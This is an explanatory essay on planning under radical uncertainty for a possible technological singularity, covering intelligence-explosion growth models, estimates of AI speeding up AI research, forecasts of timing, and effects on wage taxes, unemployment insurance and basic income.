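# Planning under radical uncertainty about a post-singularity future

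## What does it mean to plan for life after a singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition, which most writers trace to machines that surpass human intelligence, after which earlier models of society may stop working. These include models of how hiring responds to interest rates, how much tax a given national income yields, and what people will do to earn a living. Planning for life after a singularity means choosing laws, budgets and savings today for conditions in which those models may be wrong and nobody can give agreed probabilities for what will happen instead.

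The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation, from before the personal computer existed, in which John von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and adds that von Neumann seems to have had normal progress in mind. Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thinks, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Writers now use the word "singularity" for at least three different claims.

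### An explosion, a curve and a wall

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. This feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster, is called the intelligence explosion. Most of the argument follows from the definition, which guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any human. But the definition doesn't guarantee that each improvement comes faster than the last, since each may be harder to find. Good also thought such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date,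 but the argument doesn't depend on it.

An economist may associate "singularity" with a growth curve instead. An economy that grows at a steady 3 per cent a year doubles about every 23 years and never becomes infinite. But in some growth models the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the doublings take 16 years, then 8, then 4 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into 32 years, and output in the model passes every finite number before the end of that period. Mathematicians call that endpoint a singularity. People usually take it to mean that the model stops applying at some earlier date, and hardly anyone takes it as a forecast of infinite goods.

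Vinge's own claim is about prediction. He wrote that animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running what-ifs in their heads. Minds that ran those what-ifs faster still would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. He called this a point where "our old models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, already felt "an opaque wall across the future". His claim doesn't require a particular growth rate or, strictly, AI. He also listed large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect as routes to this regime.

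One of the three claims can be true while another is false. Machines might improve themselves quickly while power stations, factories and building permits hold output back. Output might accelerate because firms can copy millions of machines about as able as a human worker, even if none is ultraintelligent. Prediction might fail without either, for example because people had begun to alter their own motives. The failure of prediction is the problem for a finance ministry, and an intelligence explosion or runaway growth matters mainly as a possible cause of it. So "singularity" is most useful in the broad sense of a transition after which earlier models may stop working, which doesn't require growth to become infinite.

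A transition is sudden, or discontinuous, when it happens faster than institutions can adjust, so that policymakers can no longer rely on past data. Whether a change is sudden therefore depends on the speed of the institutions as well as the speed of the change. A tax authority that can redesign its tax base in six months could withstand a change that would ruin one that needs ten years.

Vinge thought the period before the singularity was easier to predict than what would follow. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs beforehand, eventually causing true technological unemployment. A planner can work with claims like these. But Vinge would describe the month or two after the singularity only by analogy.

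### What is missing when nobody knows

The American economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, borrowed an example from champagne making. Producers can't predict which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share bursts every year, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like labour or materials. Fire insurance also turns a possible loss into a fixed cost for someone who owns a single house. The owner can't predict a fire, but an insurer with thousands of policies can predict the yearly total well enough to set a premium. Both are examples of risk, where people know, or agree on, the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

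Knight considered a manufacturer deciding whether to make a large extension to his works. The manufacturer can put figures on some of the factors, but his decision is so nearly unique that there aren't enough similar cases to calculate his chance of being wrong. He still has an opinion and some degree of confidence in it. This condition, in which the probabilities, and perhaps the possible outcomes, are unknown or disputed, is now called radical uncertainty. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, gave examples closer to a treasury's concerns. He wrote that "we simply do not know" the price of copper twenty years ahead or "the position of private wealth-owners in the social system in 1970", which was then more than three decades away. He considered the weather only moderately uncertain, life expectancy only slightly so, and roulette not uncertain in this sense.

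Knight admitted that risk and uncertainty differ in degree, and that anyone can form a class of similar cases if "the bars are let down" far enough. The same problem affects attempts to find a base rate for a singularity. Counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions as earlier instances gives only two cases, and they resemble the expected event only in some respects. Vinge's preferred comparison, the rise of humankind, gives one. Nor could an insurer pool the event, because it would happen to everybody at once.

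A serious objection to the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty comes partly from Knight himself. He conceded that it makes no difference to conduct, because people facing a single decision treat their hunch as so many successes in so many trials and act on it. By this reasoning, a planner could give a singularity a probability of, say, 10 or 40 per cent and act on that. The economists Kay and King (2020), in *Radical Uncertainty*, think this misguided. They separate uncertainty that a person can resolve, by looking up the capital of Pennsylvania or by using a known distribution such as that of a roulette wheel, from radical uncertainty, which can't be resolved in these ways. Their stock example is COVID-19. Everyone who looked into it knew that pandemics were likely, but nobody knew enough to attach a probability to a virus emerging in Wuhan in December 2019. In their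 view, numbers for events like that give a spurious precision.

The Wuhan example is a bit too convenient. A health ministry needed the probability of some bad respiratory virus within a decade or so, not of an outbreak in Wuhan in December, and a rough estimate was better than none. The stronger objection to relying on personal probability estimates is that a ministry has to act together with people who don't share them.

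*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research institute RAND, uses "deep uncertainty", the planning literature's term for radical uncertainty, for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model that connects the driving forces, the probability distributions for its key variables, and the value of the possible outcomes. Including value goes beyond Knight's definition. Two officials could accept the same model and the same odds and still disagree about whether a country in which most adults live on transfer payments has done well. The study also proposes that planners ask which actions today are consistent with long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Planners can find a decent answer to the question about today's actions even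 when they cannot forecast the future.

A person may not know which of several outcomes will occur, or may not have thought of an outcome at all. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes the first condition as a lack of information and the second as a lack of conception. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, illustrate the second with two medicines for the same complaint. Each either brings the patient's cholesterol below a target or fails to. Each may also have a long-term side effect that no doctor has yet imagined, so the patient can't list it among the outcomes. She can still suspect that her list is incomplete and choose more cautiously because of it. Knight made some allowance for such outcomes in 1921, when he added to his factors "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Unawareness is the part of radical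 uncertainty that concerns outcomes nobody has yet conceived, and if Vinge is right about the wall, it covers much of life after a singularity.

### The parts of a policy framework

A policy framework has four parts that could stop working after a singularity: a goal, a model of how the world responds, indicators to watch, and instruments with the legal power to use them. Lempert and colleagues similarly divide planning problems into policy levers, measures, relationships, and uncertainties outside anyone's control. Their levers are close to instruments, and their relationships are close to a model. But their measures are used to rank whole simulated futures, whereas indicators are current statistics that officials can act on.

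Unemployment insurance illustrates the parts of a plan. The goal is to replace some of a worker's wage while she looks for another job. The model is that most job losses are temporary and that employed workers' contributions can support people between jobs. Officials watch the unemployment rate, new claims and vacancies. Their instruments are a payroll tax and a benefit, with a statute that sets who pays, who qualifies and for how long.

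Suppose first that the model fails because machines do the lost jobs permanently, so claims don't fall again. Take a simplified scheme that pays half the average wage to everyone out of work, funded each year by a levy on those in work. With 5 per cent of the workforce unemployed, the levy is about 2.6 per cent of wages. At 30 per cent it is about 21 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is half of every wage. At that point the scheme is like Knight's insurer in a year when all the houses catch fire. The levy climbs so steeply because each lost job adds a claimant and removes a contributor.

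The indicators could fail even while jobs are disappearing slowly enough for the scheme to cope. Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. If discouraged workers stop looking, or accept a few hours a week, the unemployment rate can stay low while wage income falls, and officials who watch that rate will think the labour market is healthy.

Policy instruments can fail even when officials have full information and understand it. If national income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, a fund that can legally collect only from payrolls may go broke while the country is richer than ever.

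The failure of the goal is odder, because it could happen even as people become better off. If machines produced so much that every adult drew a comfortable income from a public fund and few people wanted jobs, the insurance scheme would still run as designed. But it would protect people against an interruption in paid work, which would no longer matter much to them.

Distinguishing these failures is useful because they need very different repairs. A statistical office can start publishing a new series fairly quickly. Changing the tax base requires legislation, and probably a fight with whoever would pay. Choosing a new goal requires a public debate about what income support is for, which no technical office can settle.

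### Why the question has reached finance ministries

In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of late 2026, no singularity has happened, but AI companies now use their own systems to write software and to carry out parts of AI research under human direction. This is a partial version of the loop that Good described, and researchers disagree about whether it will eventually run without people. Finance ministries and the International Monetary Fund, which monitors national economies and lends to governments in trouble, have reasons to discuss the matter that don't depend on superintelligence. Governments draw much of their revenue from wages, so even a moderate shift of income away from workers would affect their budgets. They also judge whether a debt is bearable by comparing it with expected growth, and a thirty-year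 bond sold this year falls due in 2056. Such long-term commitments already rest on assumptions about decades in which a larger disruption might come.

### The argument for preparing early

The case for acting before anything has happened runs as follows.

1. A sudden break is possible: change could outrun the institutions that would have to adjust to it.
2. Existing policy frameworks rest on regularities, such as most adults living on wages, that a sudden break would end.
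3. Governments could not rebuild those frameworks in the time that the break would leave them.
4. So preparation has to come before the break.

Governments rightly ignore most possible disasters, so the argument needs more than the mere possibility of a sudden break. Either the break must be likely enough to worry about, or the stakes must be high enough to make up for a low likelihood. That depends on how likely a sudden break is, what would cause one, and when the risk of catastrophe justifies precaution. A sceptic who expects AI to spread at the pace of earlier technologies can reject the first premise without addressing the others.

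The claim about regularities is too broad to accept or reject as a whole, because unemployment insurance depends heavily on wages while other frameworks may hardly depend on them. Working out which assumptions of economic policy, government and law would fail requires examining each framework separately.

The claim about time looks the most open to challenge. If governments can adjust quickly once the signs are clear, waiting does little harm. In the spring of 2020 many governments set up enormous income-support programmes within weeks, which suggests that they can move fast when frightened. But those programmes ran largely through payroll records, tax offices and bank accounts that already existed, and people expected the old economy to come back. Evidence from scenario exercises about how officials act under pressure also bears on this claim, as does the question of how a plan can change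 as evidence arrives.

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion also requires that someone can tell today which preparations would help. Vinge saw this difficulty. He thought competition would defeat any attempt to forbid the singularity, but that people were still free to set its initial conditions, much as a small push starts an avalanche. He added that, with avalanches, it may not be clear what the right push is. The conclusion's practical value depends on whether a government can choose a policy without trusted probabilities, and whether anyone can plan for outcomes that nobody can describe. Individuals face the same difficulty in planning their own lives, with far fewer tools than governments have.

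## How likely is a sudden break, and what would cause one?

Most people who expect a sudden break think it would come from the feedback loop that Good described, in which AI improves AI. Whether such a loop speeds up or dies away depends largely on one number, which economists have begun trying to measure.

### The runaway-growth equation

Let A be the capability of AI systems, on a scale where doubling A doubles the research they can do. Suppose it grows according to

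dA/dt = cA^(1+e)

Here dA/dt is how much A rises per year, c sets the pace, and e is the strength of the feedback. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the growth rate, cA^e. If e is zero, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If e is negative, the growth rate falls as A rises. If e is positive, the growth rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at a definite date.

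In this equation, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls by e every year. The growth rate becomes infinite when the reciprocal reaches zero, which takes 1/(e × the initial growth rate) years. If e = 0.4 and growth starts at 20 per cent a year, the reciprocal starts at 1/0.2 = 5 and falls by 0.4 a year, so it reaches zero after 12.5 years.

The table gives A as a multiple of its starting value, with the yearly growth rate in brackets.

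| Years | e = 0.4 | e = 0 | e = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) |
| 5 | 3.6 (33%) | 2.7 (20%) | 2.3 (14%) |
| 10 | 56 (100%) | 7.4 (20%) | 4.3 (11%) |
| 12 | 3,125 (500%) | 11 (20%) | 5.4 (10%) |

For the first five years, the runaway path looks a lot like ordinary growth. The date of the runaway is very sensitive to e. With e = 0.04, the runaway takes 125 years to arrive, and with e at zero or below, it never does.

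### What determines the strength of the feedback

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive e from a standard economic model of research. The paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. In the model, more researchers find more ideas, but ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Once AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the number of automated researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Ideas also get harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β, so e is λ − β.

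Past growth gives a rough idea of which effect is larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains that the conventional model compares the growth of algorithm quality with the growth of the research effort behind it. If quality has grown faster, the loop should produce explosive growth once algorithms do the research themselves.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so e is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. This calculation assumes that AI has fully taken over AI research and that computing power and data never run short.

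The figure of 0.39 is shaky. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume it less than doubles, because researchers duplicate each other's work. One plausible explanation is that computing power grew alongside the research workforce, so λ includes some of the effect of better hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias the result upwards. Cutting λ to 1 and leaving β alone would put e just below zero, which is probably too low, since a change in one estimate would affect the other. Keeping the ratio of λ to β fixed would give 0.28.

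That ratio has to exceed 1 for a runaway, and in two of the three subfields the 90 per cent range for it extends below 1. But most estimates also make two errors that understate the chance of a runaway. They leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and they treat a smarter system as just a larger number of researchers.

### Why the curve stops short of infinity

In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this forecast in October 2026, a month before the date, with no sign of it coming true.

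Physical and practical limits stop real processes before they reach a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists several for AI, including the limits of silicon chips and gaps in the available training data. His more basic argument is about how long each round of self-improvement takes. If that time has a minimum, however short, AI can improve itself only a finite number of times before any given date, and since each improvement is finite, the total is too. A true singularity would require the time per round to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Ord thinks this is very unlikely, because some parts of the process, such as training a model, will always take time.

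He finds it plausible that growth will instead speed up while machines replace people in the loop, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then flatten out as it nears some ceiling.

Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay in putting improvements to use prevents the infinity in their model, but this is little comfort to a finance ministry. With a three-month delay and the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, the logarithm of A still doubles about every six months. A thousandfold improvement would become a millionfold improvement about six months later, and a trillionfold improvement about six months after that.

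In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also reject literally infinite growth for the economy as a whole. They expect growth to rise towards the rate at which computing capacity accumulates, historically 20 to 30 per cent a year. At 25 per cent, an economy doubles in size about every three years.

### How much warning there would be

Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random moments. If e is 0.39 and each improvement doubles capability, the runaway takes 19 months on average, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 10 to 32 months.

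Uncertainty about e widens the range much further. Using one published range for the ratio of λ to β, Li and colleagues get a 74 per cent chance that the loop runs away. If it does, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of e barely above zero produce enormous delays. Li and colleagues say that these figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development.

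Their results on lead time matter more to a planner. In their model, a government that needs twelve months to prepare a response, and wants a 95 per cent chance of having it ready in time, must start while capability still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The model begins with AI research already fully automated and a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government would have to start before full automation.

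An observer gets more warning of which path they are on when improvements are small. If improvements come as doublings, an observer who waits for nine of them has about 9 per cent of the expected time left. If each improvement is 1 per cent, then by the paper's formula an observer needs about 130 of them to keep the error rate at 5 per cent, which leaves about 60 per cent of the expected time. These figures assume that the observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows the normal rate in advance, whereas real observers see manuscripts, product releases and whatever the companies choose to publish.

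### The bottleneck argument

Software is only part of an economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve can hold back growth, even if machines become very good at everything else. Charles Jones has since compared the economy to a chain with weak links.

The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. At an elasticity of 0.5, making a task 10 per cent cheaper relative to others raises its relative use by only about 5 per cent. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the outputs of all the tasks, which depends mostly on the lowest values.

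Suppose every task starts out equally productive and AI makes half of them free. Unlimited output in those tasks doubles total output. The workers who did them move to the other half, which doubles output there and doubles the total again. Output ends up four times as large and then stops growing. Most of the gain comes well before the tasks are free. Making them ten times cheaper multiplies total output by 2.3, and making them a hundred times cheaper multiplies it by 3.3.

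But the ceiling rises as machines take over more tasks. It is 100 times the starting level of output when machines do 90 per cent of tasks, and 10,000 times when they do 99 per cent. If the share of tasks that still need people halved every thirty years, output would grow by a little under 5 per cent a year; if it halved every ten years, output would grow by about 15 per cent. So bottlenecks limit output at any given level of automation, but output can keep growing as long as automation keeps advancing.

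Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model. In it, research sectors improve one another's technology, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, a singularity occurs within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5 per cent automated. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough. Nobody knows whether it will, and Chan and colleagues concede that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

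Automation might well be slow. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, start from the fact that AI systems learn a task from data that people produce while doing it. In their model, if the stock of capital is fixed, the share of tasks left to workers shrinks more and more slowly, leaving a long tail of jobs that aren't worth automating. But if the economy can build up capital, the model also produces explosive growth and stagnant wages. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing several strands of this literature, argue that machines that can produce more machines would raise growth dramatically by themselves, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

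Computing power may also be a bottleneck within AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Such an explosion may still be possible if small experiments remain informative. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the AI companies hold most of the evidence.

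In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of a takeoff in ordinary economic statistics. In his model, growth accelerates if information technology substitutes easily enough for other inputs. An approaching singularity should then show up in the data, for instance as faster productivity growth or a rising share of income for owners of capital. Five of his seven tests were negative. For the two positive tests, extrapolating the trends still put the singularity about a century away.

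The tests are good evidence that no takeoff was under way when he ran them, but weaker evidence about what comes next, since his data predate the wide use of large language models and the early years of a takeoff look like ordinary growth. Farboodi and colleagues add that explosive growth can happen without the easy substitution between labour and capital that his supply-side result relies on.

### Is AI a normal technology?

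In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect it to matter a great deal, but its economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, adoption by users, and diffusion, in which organisations and rules change to make good use of the technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little at first from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The big gains came decades later, once they had rebuilt their factories around electric power. Caution and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will have time to adjust, and the two recommend that governments use that time to build resilience.

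The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is already spreading faster than this comparison suggests. People use chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise. The group worries more about AI companies themselves, which can put a better system to work on their own research almost immediately, even if hospitals and courts are slow to adopt it.

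The reply is convincing about AI companies but less so about the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about reorganisation, and a doctor can consult a chatbot without the hospital being reorganised. An AI company does mostly digital work under one management, so the electrification of factories is a poor guide to how fast it can change. It is unclear whether systems produced by a very fast research process could then speed up reorganisation in the rest of the economy. History can't settle this, because no earlier technology could redesign the organisations adopting it.

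### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Chan and colleagues collect figures published by AI companies that show AI doing a fast-growing share of the companies' research. At Anthropic, the share of approved code that AI systems wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that delegating work to AI is speeding up its development of new systems. It adds that AI can't yet design its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

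These figures deserve some suspicion because Anthropic sells the systems in question and used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent. More importantly, AI's share of the work does not measure how much it speeds up research. If writing code takes up a quarter of a research project and AI does 80 per cent of the coding instantly, the project still takes 80 per cent as long as before, so research is only 1.25 times as fast.

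OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026 the company measured 3.1 workdays of AI agent running time for every human workday. This measures how long the agents ran, not how much they contributed, and OpenAI notes that growth in computing power makes the figure harder to interpret. Its latest system, GPT-6, still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

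*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, called self-sustaining acceleration. AI meets it when it can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour or computing power from outside. Chan and colleagues read the analysis as showing that productivity gains have not reached that threshold, though newer systems are probably getting close. Cunningham and colleagues list the return to research outside steady growth among the things still to be measured. This is a large gap, because an explosion would take place outside steady growth.

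The evidence so far supports a partial loop with a real but poorly measured effect on speed. It doesn't show that e is positive.

### Forecasts of timing

Growiec and Prettner collect estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. The term usually means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They define it more strictly, as machines that do every economically valuable task better than people.

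| Source | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) and the AI Futures Project (2025) | 2027 |
| Median forecast on the website Metaculus, April 2026 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's "direct approach" model | 2033 |
| Cotra's "bio anchors" model | 2040 |
| Survey of AI researchers, published in 2024 | 2047 |

The twenty-year spread is partly due to the sources forecasting different events. But it also leaves out some disagreement, because each date is the middle of a wide range. The latest date comes from a survey that predates the systems now doing a large part of AI companies' research, so it deserves less weight than its number of respondents might suggest. The earliest dates assume that recent trends continue. Chan and colleagues extend one such trend, in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and tentatively estimate that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by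 mid-2028. They also take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within the next few years.

A sudden break also requires the feedback to be strong enough, so none of these dates is a forecast of one. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates about a 50 per cent chance that the software loop alone would sustain accelerating progress, 65 per cent for a loop through better chip technology and 80 per cent for one through chip production. By these estimates, the hardware loops are more likely to sustain acceleration, but they depend on factories that take years to build, so they would leave institutions more time.

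All three odds assume that AI has already taken over the relevant work. A planner who thought there was a 40 per cent chance of fully automated AI research by 2035 would put the chance that this happens and a software-only acceleration follows at about 20 per cent. Other people could defend 5 per cent or 50 per cent from the same evidence, but even 5 per cent is too high to ignore for an event on this scale.

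### A sudden break without explosive growth

Steady progress can also cause change faster than institutions can respond if many decisions depend on the same threshold. Suppose an AI system that can do a clerk's job costs eight times the clerk's wage, and the cost halves every year. For three years employers have no financial reason to switch, and employment figures show no effect. A year later the system costs half as much as the clerk, and every employer has the same reason to switch. A government that waits for job losses and then needs three years to change the law would act long after most of the jobs had gone.

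A sudden break is more likely because software is easy to copy. Training new workers takes years, and each factory needs its own new machine, but a company can release a software update to thousands of firms on the same day. If those firms all rely on a handful of AI models, they will gain new abilities and make the same mistakes at the same time.

Threats and defences can also develop at different speeds. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time. AI that shortened only the design stage for both would leave health authorities further behind, even if the economy kept growing at 2 per cent a year.

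## Which assumptions of economic policy would fail?

Governments collect taxes, pay benefits and judge the health of the economy on the assumption that most adults earn a living by working. AI could undermine that assumption within a few years, even if economic growth never accelerates sharply. Other parts of economic policy, such as public borrowing and the appraisal of big construction projects, depend on the economy continuing to grow at about 2 per cent a year. How badly each policy would fail depends on how much employment and growth change.

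### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out how output, wages and jobs in the United States would change by 2030 under different assumptions about AI. It attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. Anthropic published it through its research institute.

The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, that are each done many times. Each time, either a worker or capital (which includes software and computing power) does the task, depending on which is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so cheap contract reviews can't make up for a shortage of electricians. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 per cent of American workers. The income from a task goes to the owners of capital if AI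 does it alone, but stays with labour if AI helps a worker do it. People who lose cognitive jobs have to look for work elsewhere, and few can quickly become electricians.

The scenarios differ in how much work AI does, how much it raises productivity, and how hard it is for people who lose their jobs to find new ones. The labour share in the table is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital.

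| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
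| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, because they start from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026. A finance ministry can't yet tell from economic data which scenario it is in.

Even the extreme scenario is milder than a singularity. It leaves out robots, so AI can't take over physical work. This is the main reason Korinek and his co-authors stop at 2030. The scenario also leaves out catastrophes, politics, recessions and financial crises. The model can't produce explosive growth, because it omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Policies that fail in the extreme scenario would probably fail in a singularity too, and some that survive the scenario might also fail.

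### Taxes on labour

Governments that rely on taxing wages assume that labour income will grow about as fast as the economy. In the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is a third higher than it would have been without AI, but the labour share is a quarter lower, so total labour income in the model is only 0.5 per cent higher. Capital income is 81 per cent higher. Even without AI, national income in 2030 would be about 7 per cent above its mid-2026 level.

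The tax base would shift more than shrink, but towards income that governments tax lightly. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that the US federal government would collect about 15 per cent of the extra capital income that AI generates for the richest fifth of households, compared with about 26 per cent of that group's income overall. The marginal tax rate on new equipment, which would include most computing hardware, is only about 6 per cent. Shareholders can also put off paying tax on their gains until they sell, and their heirs may never pay it.

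If a government taxes labour income at 24 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, its revenue in the extreme scenario is about 24 per cent higher than without AI. Output is 32 per cent higher, so revenue falls from about 20 per cent of national income to about 19, which is manageable. A pension scheme that depends on payroll taxes does much worse, because its revenue hardly changes while the average wage, which determines the size of new American pensions, is almost 10 per cent higher.

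Compensating the workers who lose income would cost far more than the lost revenue. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' total income at its no-AI level would take a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security (pensions) and Medicare (health care for older people) combined. Raising all of it from capital would require another 16 per cent of capital income, roughly doubling the 15 per cent tax rate. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 per cent better off than without AI, if the higher tax didn't drive away much investment.

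Compensating workers uses up much more of the economic gain if AI displaces many of them without being far more productive than they were. In one variant of the model, output rises by only 7 per cent, and compensating cognitive workers takes 84 per cent of the gain.

Labour income also holds up in the extreme scenario only because people outside cognitive work earn a third more. Robots could take that away. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes an economy in which machines can do any work that people can:

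Y = A F(K, L + M)

Output Y depends on technology A, on traditional capital K, and on labour L and machines M added together. Since the industrial revolution, wages have risen because labour was scarce and nobody could manufacture more of it. In this equation, a machine is as good as a worker, and factories can make more machines. No employer would pay a person more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job, so wages would fall as machines became cheaper, and payroll taxes would bring in less and less.

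A more immediate problem for many countries is that automation can move part of their tax base abroad. If a firm in Manila replaces its call-centre staff with a service from California, the Philippines loses the wages, and much of the new capital income goes to the United States, where the Philippine treasury can't easily tax it.

A tax on consumption would survive a break better than a payroll tax, since owners of capital pay it when they spend, whatever the source of their income. A government could also own shares in companies. Dynan and colleagues point out that companies work hard to reduce their taxable profits, but they do so to leave more for their shareholders. A government that owned shares would benefit from those efforts. It would also have to decide which companies to invest in and whether to use its votes, and it would lose money when share prices fell.

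### Social insurance tied to a job

American unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. That limit assumes most people can find suitable work within six months. The usual search takes about three months, but when Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, the median respondent expected someone who loses a job to AI in 2030 to need about eight months to find work in a new occupation.

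Even people who find new work may earn less than before, and unemployment insurance does not cover that loss. Dynan and colleagues cite a study of American telephone operators who lost their jobs to mechanical switches. Ten years later, they tended to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

Wage insurance is meant for that person. A federal programme, which Congress let lapse in 2022, paid workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from $80,000 a year to $50,000 would have received $15,000 a year, subject to the programme's limits. Studies found that eligible workers were more likely to be employed after losing their jobs than similar ineligible workers, and that the two groups' long-run earnings were about the same.

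But wage insurance assumes that there is a new job to take. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI gradually raises the unemployment rate by 2 percentage points and lowers the share of adults in the labour force by 4 points. People without a new job would get nothing from wage insurance, and training would help them only if it led to one. Those who had health insurance through their employer, as many Americans do, would also lose it, and years without earnings would mean a smaller pension.

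Payments that don't depend on a work record could survive this. A universal basic income, which gives everyone the same regular payment, doesn't have to distinguish people who lost their jobs to AI from people who lost them for other reasons. The obstacle is the cost. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so the extra output in the extreme scenario would be worth nearly $10 trillion. A basic income that looks unaffordable today could become affordable after a break, if the government had found a way to tax the gains.

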